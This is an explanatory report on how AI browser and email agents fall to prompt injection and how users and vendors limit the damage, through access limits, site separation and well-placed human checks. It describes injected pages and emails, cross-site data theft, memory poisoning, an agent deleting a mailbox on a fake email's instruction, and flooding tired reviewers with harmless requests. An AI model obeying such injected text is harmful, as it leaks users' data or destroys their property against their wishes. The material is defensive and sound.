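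Suppose an agent has a 5.8% chance per year of falling for an injection, as it would if one page in 10,000 were hostile and 5.83% of injections worked. If a successful attack could cost £10,000, the expected loss is £580 a year. If the user removes the agent's access to the bank account, so that an attack could cost at most £500, the expected loss falls by 95% to £29 a year. To get the same reduction from permission prompts, the user would have to refuse 95% of harmful actions, but Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

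As with permission rules, a limit is dependable only if the harness enforces it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three abilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away.

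Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The third, the ability to send data out, is the hardest to remove, because any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link to click can do it. A mailbox can supply all three by itself. For example, OpenAI's iCloud Mail plugin from October 2026 lets ChatGPT search and read messages, manage drafts and send email (MacRumors, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down*, 2026).

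Willison warns users that vendors have fixed many such flaws in their own products, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out, but can't do this for combinations of tools that users put together themselves. He also distrusts filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. His estimate that a model has "a very good chance" of obeying a hostile page is out of date for the most resistant models, which now refuse nearly every attack in some tests. But the trifecta still shows what an attacker could take when an attack succeeds.

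Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" covers any lasting effect, such as deleting a file or placing an order. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* describes a 2025 test in which a fake email told Claude to delete all the user's messages "for security reasons", and Claude did so without asking. No data left the mailbox, so this isn't the kind of theft the trifecta describes, but the Rule of Two covers it because the agent read a stranger's email, had access to the mailbox and could delete messages.

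In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed this improvement. He later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent without any private data can still do harm if it reads hostile text and can act. For example, it could send fifty unwanted quote requests in its user's name. Meta itself warns developers not to treat the rule as sufficient.

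For tasks that need all three abilities, Willison tells users to avoid the combination entirely, while Meta permits it under supervision, such as a person approving actions. Human approval has the same weaknesses as permission prompts, and Meta acknowledges that a user might blindly confirm a warning.

Counting abilities per session is also weak because Meta assumes that a new session starts with a fresh context, but many agents keep a memory between sessions. In a July 2026 preprint, the University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab found that hostile text planted in memory files could successfully attack later sessions. A user who separates risky browsing from private work should therefore turn memory off for the browsing.

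### When one agent can read several sites

Browsers already place a strong limit on what a website can read. Under the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, one website can't read what another shows the user. For example, a hostile page in one tab can't read a bank's page open in the next.

An agent in the browser may be able to read two sites that the browser normally keeps separate. If hostile text on one site takes control of the agent, the attacker can use the agent's access to the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) that the separation between sites is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

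Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026. They built pages on two domains, each with a harmless fact about an invented person called Alice, such as an animal she liked. If an agent's answer about one page included the animal from the other domain, the agent had read across the boundary between the domains.

| Product | Read another site's content embedded in a page | Read other sites' open tabs | Typed into a page when asked | Followed instructions on a test page |
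|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | yes | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | yes, except passwords | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no |
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |

They demonstrated data theft between sites only in ChatGPT Atlas. With Agent Mode on, the agent passed text in both directions between a page and another site embedded in it. The more worrying direction is from the page to the embedded site, because something like an embedded advertisement could then receive text from the user's email.

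Roesner and Kohlbrenner limited their demonstration to their own test pages, with a simplified injection and no real user data. They didn't show theft from a bank site open in another tab, which Atlas in Agent Mode couldn't read. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete attack with a working injection.

The agents in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could read content from another site and act on pages, so they met the preconditions for theft. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't demonstrate any theft, because the agents refused their simple test instruction. One refusal isn't much evidence of safety, since the researchers weren't trying to write a sophisticated injection.

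Copilot in Edge illustrates the trifecta. It freely read tabs from different sites but apparently couldn't type into any of them, so an attacker had no obvious way to get data out through a form. The tests didn't always show whether an agent was unable to do something or its model had merely refused. That matters because a better injection might overcome a refusal.

In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Their later advice to the public is a little milder. They urge caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome because it can run its own code inside pages, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research, although two other companies' products did as well.

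### What vendors have changed since the tests

The risk remains after the end of Atlas. OpenAI's Chrome extension can now read a user's open tabs and, with permission, act on sites where the user is already signed in, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. In that respect it can reach more than Atlas could in Agent Mode. The extension has broad browser permissions, and OpenAI relies on confirmations and lists of allowed and blocked sites to restrict how the agent uses them.

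OpenAI's cloud browser offers more separation because it runs on a remote computer, away from the user's tabs, cookies and passwords, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains. Since 25 August, users have been able to sign in to websites there through a form that hides the password from the model. An injection in the cloud browser can't reach a bank account that is open only on the user's laptop, but it might reach other accounts the user has signed in to remotely. The session stays on OpenAI's computer after the task ends, according to Notebookcheck.

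Anthropic has added an automated reviewer that runs in auto mode and might block an attempt to send one site's data to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results don't describe that mode, because they tested Claude for Chrome with the "Act without asking" setting (now called "Skip all approvals"), which runs no automatic checks on actions.

Google's Origin Sets feature limits the agent in Chrome to sites related to its task. This comes closest to rebuilding the old separation. Google described it in December 2025, before the tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether hostile text could influence that decision.

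### Limits a user can set today

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browsing | Reading the user's accounts or acting in them | No saved details or member prices, and the user finishes anything behind a login |
| Separate profile or account | Reaching accounts the user hasn't signed in to there | Extra sign-ins, and no help with the accounts left out |
| Read-only access | Sending, changing or deleting through that connection | The user carries out every action |
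| Named sites | Reading from or sending data to other sites | The agent can't discover useful sites by itself |
| Drafts instead of sending | Messages going out before the user reads them | The user opens, reads and sends each one |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | Larger purchases fail |

An agent can do many useful tasks without signing in to websites. At launch, OpenAI's cloud browser worked only on public pages and couldn't sign in or pay. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists tasks such as finding flights, checking restaurant availability and requesting quotes through public forms. It also lists tracking a package with information from a connected email account. An agent with that connection can read private data even though its browser is logged out, so a user who wants to keep private data from the agent also has to disconnect the email account.

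A separate browser profile is more convenient when the agent needs some accounts but not others. Anthropic recommends a profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. ChatGPT users have a similar choice. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* distinguishes the browser built into the desktop app from the user's regular Chrome, where the agent can use sites the user is already signed in to. Choosing Chrome saves a few sign-ins but puts far more of the user's accounts at risk.

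Read-only access to a mailbox stops the agent from sending email, but an agent that can also browse the web could still leak the mailbox's contents through a website. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode closes both routes. On personal accounts, it blocks live access and write actions in connected apps, leaving only data that ChatGPT has already synced, according to The Context's *OpenAI Ships Lockdown Mode* (2026). It also limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*.

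Strict limits make an agent much less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results may be missing or stale, and lists deep research and agent mode among the features it disables. The mode therefore protects people mainly by removing the agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that it has been available even on free accounts since June 2026, but OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* notes that the mode doesn't affect memory or Codex's network access.

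Claude's Chrome extension can restrict the agent to named sites. With manual approval, Claude lists the sites it plans to use and must ask before using any others. ChatGPT's built-in browser asks before using each new site unless the user chooses a more permissive setting, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Restricting the agent to named sites works best when the user trusts everything on them. Even a trustworthy shop may show reviews written by strangers, and if its site has a messaging feature, an attacker could receive data without the agent leaving the site. In the insurance task, limiting the agent to three insurers would also stop it from finding a cheaper fourth.

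An agent asked only to draft an email can still send it if its mail tool allows sending. To prevent this, the user has to disable sending in the settings or, if that isn't possible, leave the mailbox unconnected and paste the message that needs a reply into the chat. Pasting also means the agent sees one message instead of years of correspondence, though the user has to copy the reply back.

Spending caps are less common than bans on purchases. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude in Chrome can't make purchases in any mode, and OpenAI's cloud browser couldn't complete payments at launch. If an agent can make payments, its user could cap its spending with a prepaid card that holds only the price of the purchase. This limits the loss but doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing.

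Anthropic also prohibits permanent deletions, which would cover the 2025 mailbox test. Its guide doesn't explain whether separate software enforces each ban or the model has only been trained to comply. Relying on training is weaker than enforcing a ban in separate software, because an injection attacks the model itself.

### Which actions can be undone

A late check is useful only if the user can reverse the action. A user can delete a bad draft alone, but cancelling a ticket requires the seller's cooperation and may cost money. Nobody can retrieve private information once a stranger has read it, and a user can change a leaked password but not a leaked date of birth or diagnosis.

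Whether an action can be undone also depends on how soon someone discovers the mistake. A ticket that is refundable for a day can't be refunded if the buyer notices a week later. People rarely notice hidden attacks, so they may not discover a harmful action in time to reverse it.

### Six tasks, graded

The grades below combine how easily something could go wrong unnoticed with how much permanent harm it could do. They are judgements, since nobody has measured the rate of harm for each task, and are based on the access described in the table.

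| Task | Who can write the content | Private data present | What the agent can do | Can it be undone? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a public report | One known publisher | None | Answer only | Nothing to undo | Low |
| Research a purchase, logged out | Sellers, reviewers, any website | Only what the user types | Open pages and fill in public forms | Mostly, since the user makes the purchase | Low to medium |
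| Summarise an inbox | Anyone who knows the address | The whole mailbox | Answer only, with sending and live browsing off | Nothing to undo | Medium |
| Reply to email | Anyone who knows the address | The whole mailbox | Send messages | No | High |
| Buy a ticket | Sellers, resellers, advertisers | Name, payment details, perhaps an account | Spend money | Sometimes, for a fee | High |
| Fill in a benefits form | Mostly the government agency | Income, health, identity numbers | Submit a formal declaration | Partly, often slowly | High |

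Summarizing a public report is the easiest case because the agent has only one of the three abilities in the trifecta. Even if the report contained a prompt injection, the agent would have no private data to leak and no tools to act with. The grade would change if the user asked for the summary in a browser signed in to all their accounts, because the agent would then have much more access than the task needs.

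Purchase research exposes the agent to far more hostile and biased text. Meta's example of a research assistant therefore runs in a browser without the user's logins and has little private information beyond the initial request. The remaining risk is mostly a biased recommendation, which may lead the user to buy a worse product. Comparing insurers by their published prices belongs in this risk grade, but attaching the policy document moves the task to a higher one.

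Any attacker who knows an email address can send messages to its inbox, which may also contain password resets, medical letters and other people's secrets. Turning off both sending and live browsing keeps the grade at medium because an injection then has few ways to get data out. If either is on, the agent can read an attacker's text, see private data and send that data out, so the grade should be high.

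Letting the agent reply to messages gives it a way to send private details out. Meta suggests letting its example agent send only to trusted recipients, but a reply to a stranger goes to whoever wrote the message, who could be an attacker, so even an agent that can write to nobody else could leak private details. If the agent can only write drafts and the user reads each one before sending it, the risk falls to medium, because the user would have to miss the private detail in a short text that will go out under their own name.

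Ticket buying has a high grade because the agent can pay a fake seller or buy a ticket for the wrong date. But this loss is easier to limit than the loss from a leaked mailbox. A prepaid card caps it. The user can also pay personally after the agent finds the ticket, which makes the agent's task close to ordinary purchase research. In Meta's example, a travel assistant needs human confirmation for every reservation or payment.

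Unlike the other tasks, the benefits form involves almost no content from strangers if the agent reads only the official site, so it can satisfy the Rule of Two with B and C. If the agent also searches forums for help with the form, it reads strangers' text and has all three abilities. Even without the forums, the task deserves a high grade because the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. A wrong income figure could delay a payment or lead to a demand for repayment, and the user has signed the declaration. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage or act on sensitive information. It is safer for the agent to explain the questions in a separate chat while the user fills in the answers.

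### What limits can't fix

Limits on the agent don't stop the user from acting on false information it passes on. OpenAI warns that even in Lockdown Mode, an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file could affect the accuracy of an answer. Suppose an inbox summary falsely reports that a builder has changed his bank details, and the user pays the new account. The agent stayed within its limits, since it only read and summarised. Meta places misinformation outside the scope of its rule, among the lower-consequence results of injection, but in this case the user could lose as much money as in a theft.

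False information can also stay in an agent's chat history after the agent leaves the page it came from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents mixed facts from different sites in their chat history. They suggest that an agent might recognise a phishing page when it visits, then later give the user the page's false phone number as the bank's. They didn't demonstrate this with a real bank, but it would require neither a prompt injection nor a way to send data out.

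When a task needs all three abilities, splitting it into separate sessions can help. In the insurance task, the agent could first browse without the policy document and save the insurers' published prices and conditions. A second session, with no web access or mail tool, could then compare those notes with the policy and write the draft. The notes might contain hostile text, so the second session is safe from data theft only because it cannot send anything out. Meta describes a similar one-way switch, in which an agent browses first and loses the ability to communicate before it opens private systems.

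The split leaves some work to the user. Personal quotes usually depend on details from the policy, so the user has to type those into the insurers' forms or settle for published prices. Replying to strangers' email is even harder to split, because the agent needs the earlier correspondence to write a useful answer and the answer has to go to someone outside. For such tasks, the user can limit the agent's access to one conversation, but somebody still has to read the reply before it goes out.

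## How many checks a person can afford

Even a tightly limited agent leaves some decisions to its user, such as whether to send a reply or pay for a ticket. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a typical decision took 33 seconds when the prompt explained the consequence. At that speed, someone who spends ten minutes a day on permission prompts can answer about 18. The insurance task might produce four prompts, so ten minutes would cover four or five such tasks.

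### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss the user avoids by refusing, and *c* is the cost of the check. Ten seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour costs about 8 cents.

The two cases below are illustrative, and only their catch rates come from experiments. The 13.6% rate is from Anthropic's testers, and the 60% rate is close to what Yan's participants achieved when they approved each action.

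| | Routine click | Purchase confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (*p*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Catch rate (*d*) | 13.6% | 60% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $500 | $500 |
| Value of the check | 0.7 cents | $3 |
| Cost of the check (*c*) | 8 cents | 8 cents |

Checking a routine click costs about 12 times as much as it saves, while confirming a purchase saves 36 times its cost. More careful reading wouldn't make the routine check worthwhile, because even a perfect reviewer would save only 5 cents. At the catch rate assumed here, the routine check would pay for itself if more than about 1 in 800 actions were harmful, or if the possible loss were above roughly $6,100.

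Wrong refusals add to the cost. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts, and most of the refused requests are probably harmless. If each wrong refusal costs $1 in delay, this adds at most 3 cents per prompt.

The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, and users rarely know *p*. It also uses averages, which are a poor guide to losses a person couldn't recover from. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 has an average cost of $5, but most people would pay more than that to avoid it. For losses of that size, removing the agent's access is better than relying on a check.

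It also treats each check as independent, but an early mistake can spoil later steps, and each prompt can leave the user less attentive to the next.

### Where to put a check in a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when an agent should stop and ask whether its work so far is correct. They first watched eight people use three agents on five tasks each. People usually looked at the final result and, if something seemed wrong, searched the agent's history from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first mistake, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

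The researchers turned this pattern into a model that places checks so as to minimise the expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from *i* to the end of the task is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *A* + *P*₀ × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*ₘ × (*D*ₘ + *F*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1))

- *A* is the time the user needs to check the result at step *j*.
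- *P*₀ is the chance that every step since *i* is correct.
- *P*ₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*. The sum covers each step from *i* + 1 to *j*.
- *D*ₘ is the time the user needs to find the mistake, *F*ₘ the time to explain the correction, and *R*ₘ the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end.

A program starts at the last step, which always needs a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each earlier point.

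The number of checks worth making depends largely on how long it takes to redo work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 12-step task, and each step takes ten seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo ten steps, which takes 100 seconds. Also checking after step 4 reduces this to two steps, or 20 seconds.

When mistakes are rare, the best number of steps between checks is roughly:

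*k* ≈ √(2*A* / (*e* × (*g* + *r*)))

In this formula, *e* is the chance of a mistake per step, *g* is the time to inspect one step while looking for the mistake, and *r* is the time to redo one step. The formula is a shortcut derived from the model, and Zhou and colleagues don't use it. The table assumes ten seconds per check and three seconds to inspect a step, as in one of their simulations.

| Chance of a mistake per step | Redoing a step takes 10 seconds | Redoing a step takes 60 seconds |
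|---|---|---|
| 9% | Check every 4 steps | Check every 2 steps |
| 1% | Check every 12 steps | Check every 6 steps |

Checks therefore need to be earlier and more frequent when mistakes would take a lot of work to redo. In the insurance task, a good time to check is just after the agent has chosen the three insurers, because looking at three names takes a few seconds and a bad choice would waste all the form-filling that follows. If nobody can undo an action, the check has to come before it.

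### Testing the model with users

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person supervised each task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. Each of these six runs contained a mistake modelled on a real agent failure, and a seventh run contained none.

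With the checkpoints, a task took 229 seconds on average instead of 265, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, checkpoints made the task 4.5% slower, because the earlier checks had found nothing. Even so, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints.

These results may not apply to someone who is doing something else while the agent works. Participants spent nearly 80% of the time waiting for the agent, and the model counts a second of waiting the same as a second of checking. Someone who has left the room doesn't lose the waiting time, and a checkpoint could delay their task because the agent would stop until they came back.

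The simulated agent was also unreliable by current standards. To place the checkpoints, the researchers assumed that it got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, which gives it about a one in three chance of finishing a task without a mistake. In a simulated 16-step task with 99% accuracy per step, the model placed a single check, at the end. The agent in Kumar and colleagues' test fully solved 80% of its desktop tasks, equivalent to 98.6% accuracy per step if each task took 16 steps. At that accuracy, checkpoints save little or no time.

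The model also assumes that a user who checks a wrong result will recognise it and find the mistake. In the first part of the study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model doesn't account for money, privacy or embarrassment either. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. As agents improve, high stakes become the main reason to interrupt them.

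### When more prompts mean less safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when each prompt tires the person who answers it. An automated guard gives every action a risk score. It sends the riskier actions to a human reviewer and lets the others run. The reviewer's reliability *r*, which here means the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests they have already handled:

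*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. If *C* is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th. It stays at 20% after that.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions by coding agents and varied the share that went to the reviewer.

| Capacity (*C*) | Best share to send | Harm that gets through at the best share | Harm that gets through when everything is sent |
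|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending everything to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 42% at the best setting. Most of the extra requests are harmless, and they tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive.

This result follows largely from the assumptions. Turan didn't measure fatigue in people, and says so. The simulation assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, and it assumes how fast and how far the reviewer's reliability then falls. Turan also personally decided which actions were dangerous, and classed 83 of the 125 that way. That high proportion helps explain why the best setting still sends the reviewer 80 requests, far more than they can handle well. In ordinary use, where harmful actions are rare, the best share of actions to send for review could be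 much smaller.

Which actions count as dangerous is also debatable. When Turan had a language model judge the actions in three roles, it rated 87 of them safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. Real people may disagree in other ways, but a guard that reserves a person's attention for risky actions still has to rely on someone's judgment of which actions are risky.

The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with reviewers getting worse as their load increases. But catch rates are much higher in the simulation, where even an exhausted reviewer catches 20%, more than a fresh tester does.

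If 1,000 dangerous requests arrive after the 50th prompt, users who see every request and catch 5% stop 50 of them. If a filter instead shows users 90% of the dangerous requests and removes enough harmless ones to keep them at their early catch rate of 17%, they stop 153. Users would stop more dangerous requests with the filter than without it as long as it showed them at least 30% of those requests, so the measured rates support the claim that fewer prompts can be safer. Even with the filter, though, 847 of the 1,000 get through, so reducing the number of prompts doesn't make inattentive users reliable reviewers.

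There is a little evidence beyond simulations that checking selected cases works better than spreading attention over all of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more than blanket oversight at the same low rate of false alarms.

An attacker could also exploit a reviewer's fatigue by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let this attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 filler actions. With a guard that sent only 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 filler actions. Both results depend on the same assumed fatigue curve, so they illustrate the danger but don't measure it.

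### Fatigue over months

Reviewers may also become less careful over much longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to public software projects. It compared each person's earlier and later reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewing experience.

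Yu and colleagues favour habituation as an explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But neither finding rules out that the agents' code improved. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study had no direct measure of quality.

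Even in the last tenth, these reviewers approved only 42.4% of submissions, whereas Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This may be because people choose to start a code review as a separate task, while a permission prompt interrupts other work.

### Longer tasks

In a longer task, a mistake is more likely and can spoil more work. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a ten-step task has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake, and a 100-step task has a 63% chance. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo about half a step on average in the short task and 37 steps in the long one, which is about 70 times as much rework for a task ten times as long.

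Checking also takes longer because there is more to read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words of agent output for a single user request. Reading all of that output would take over 13 minutes at an ordinary speed of 238 words a minute.

Many organisations still keep tasks short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed also mostly delegated small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and the final review easier. Their habits may not work for a job that runs overnight.

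Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another comparison, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. Over 1,000 tasks, that is 96 extra reviews. The system that needed less review may have been better at identifying its doubtful results, which would let reviewers spend their time on those.

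### Several agents at once

While one agent works, its user can start another. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly did this, and eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. They sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, or lost track of which session was doing what. One described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

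If an agent works for *w* minutes between questions and each answer takes *a* minutes, one person can keep up with at most 1 + *w*/*a* agents. With ten minutes of work and two-minute answers, the limit is six agents, which leaves the person no time for anything else. The formula assumes that the agents never ask at the same moment and that the person needs no time to remember what each one is doing.

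Checks can get worse well before that limit. Suppose someone can check 18 prompts a day carefully, catching 60% of harmful requests, and clicks through the rest, catching 5%. (These numbers are invented, though close to measured rates.) With one agent that produces 20 prompts a day, the person catches about 55% of harmful requests overall. With three such agents, that falls to about 22%, while the number of harmful requests probably triples.

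*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can develop long before a visible failure. Someone still answers the prompts, so nothing looks wrong from outside.

Better software can help people supervise more agents. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. On average, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. A dashboard that shows which agents are waiting may not make their work any easier to judge.

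Supervising several agents may also be tiring in itself. Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers, and 14% of those who used AI said it had caused them mental fatigue. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), people who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents were most at risk. The survey relies on self-reports, and people with several agents may have had heavier workloads to begin with.

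### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

A person's capacity for checking can also shrink over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that good supervision needs. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

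They apply this to agents, arguing that agents produce more material than users can follow, so users turn to shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it reads well. As the agent does more of the work, users get less practice at the task and become worse at recognising mistakes. If developers then treat users' approvals as a sign of success, training may reward agents for producing confident summaries and simple plans that tired people approve, which would make careful checking even harder.

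Older research supports the first part of the argument well. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises studies in which more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but left operators less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation failed.

The evidence on loss of skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of specialists who perform colonoscopies with AI, and early evidence on brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Neither group was supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a deployed product.

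People who answer fewer prompts get less practice, but they can keep their skills by sometimes doing the underlying task without the agent. Skills fade over months, whereas too many prompts can dull someone's attention within an hour.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies in six groups. The last column below is a judgement about a person using an agent at home.

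| Group | Example | Evidence they cite | Usable alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Write down your own view before seeing the agent's | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions | Yes |
| Choice of decisions | Review a finished batch of changes together | Design guidance and small studies of agent interfaces | If the product allows it |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Plant known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them | Fake threats in airport baggage screening | Needs the vendor |
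| Training | Regularly do the task without AI | Research on how professionals lose skills | Yes |
| Workload | Take breaks and rotate reviewers | Studies of rest and of drone supervision, and pilots' duty limits | Breaks only |
| Roles | Give the check to someone who doesn't benefit from approval | Research on what makes oversight effective | Rarely |

Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work, and nobody has tested the remedies together on people who supervise agents. Two of the monitoring ideas are new and untested. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. The other is to track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

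Some remedies also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation too, along with a second look at long runs of approvals, but someone who works alone has nobody to rotate with.

Friction uses up the same attention it is meant to protect. Suppose a person takes a minute to write down what they expect before checking a purchase, and this raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%. At $30 an hour, that minute costs 50 cents. If the purchase has a 1 in 100 chance of losing $500, the extra protection is worth $1, which justifies the minute. The routine click doesn't justify it, because even perfect protection there is worth only 5 cents.

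Mitchell and colleagues argue that we can't assume people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as the work unfolds. They accept that clearer logs and explanations help, but don't think better tools will fully solve the problem. Logs and explanations also require attention, and they can make people trust a wrong answer, as the new display in the last Microsoft study seemed to do.

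Planted errors are one of the more promising ideas because they both provide practice and measure the catch rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who answers ten a week will see a dangerous one about every two years. Adding one harmless fake for every 20 prompts would give them an example every two weeks. Collecting 20 results would take about nine months, and someone who caught ten of the 20 could have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%. A vendor could learn much more, much faster, by pooling results from many users, as Anthropic did with its testers.
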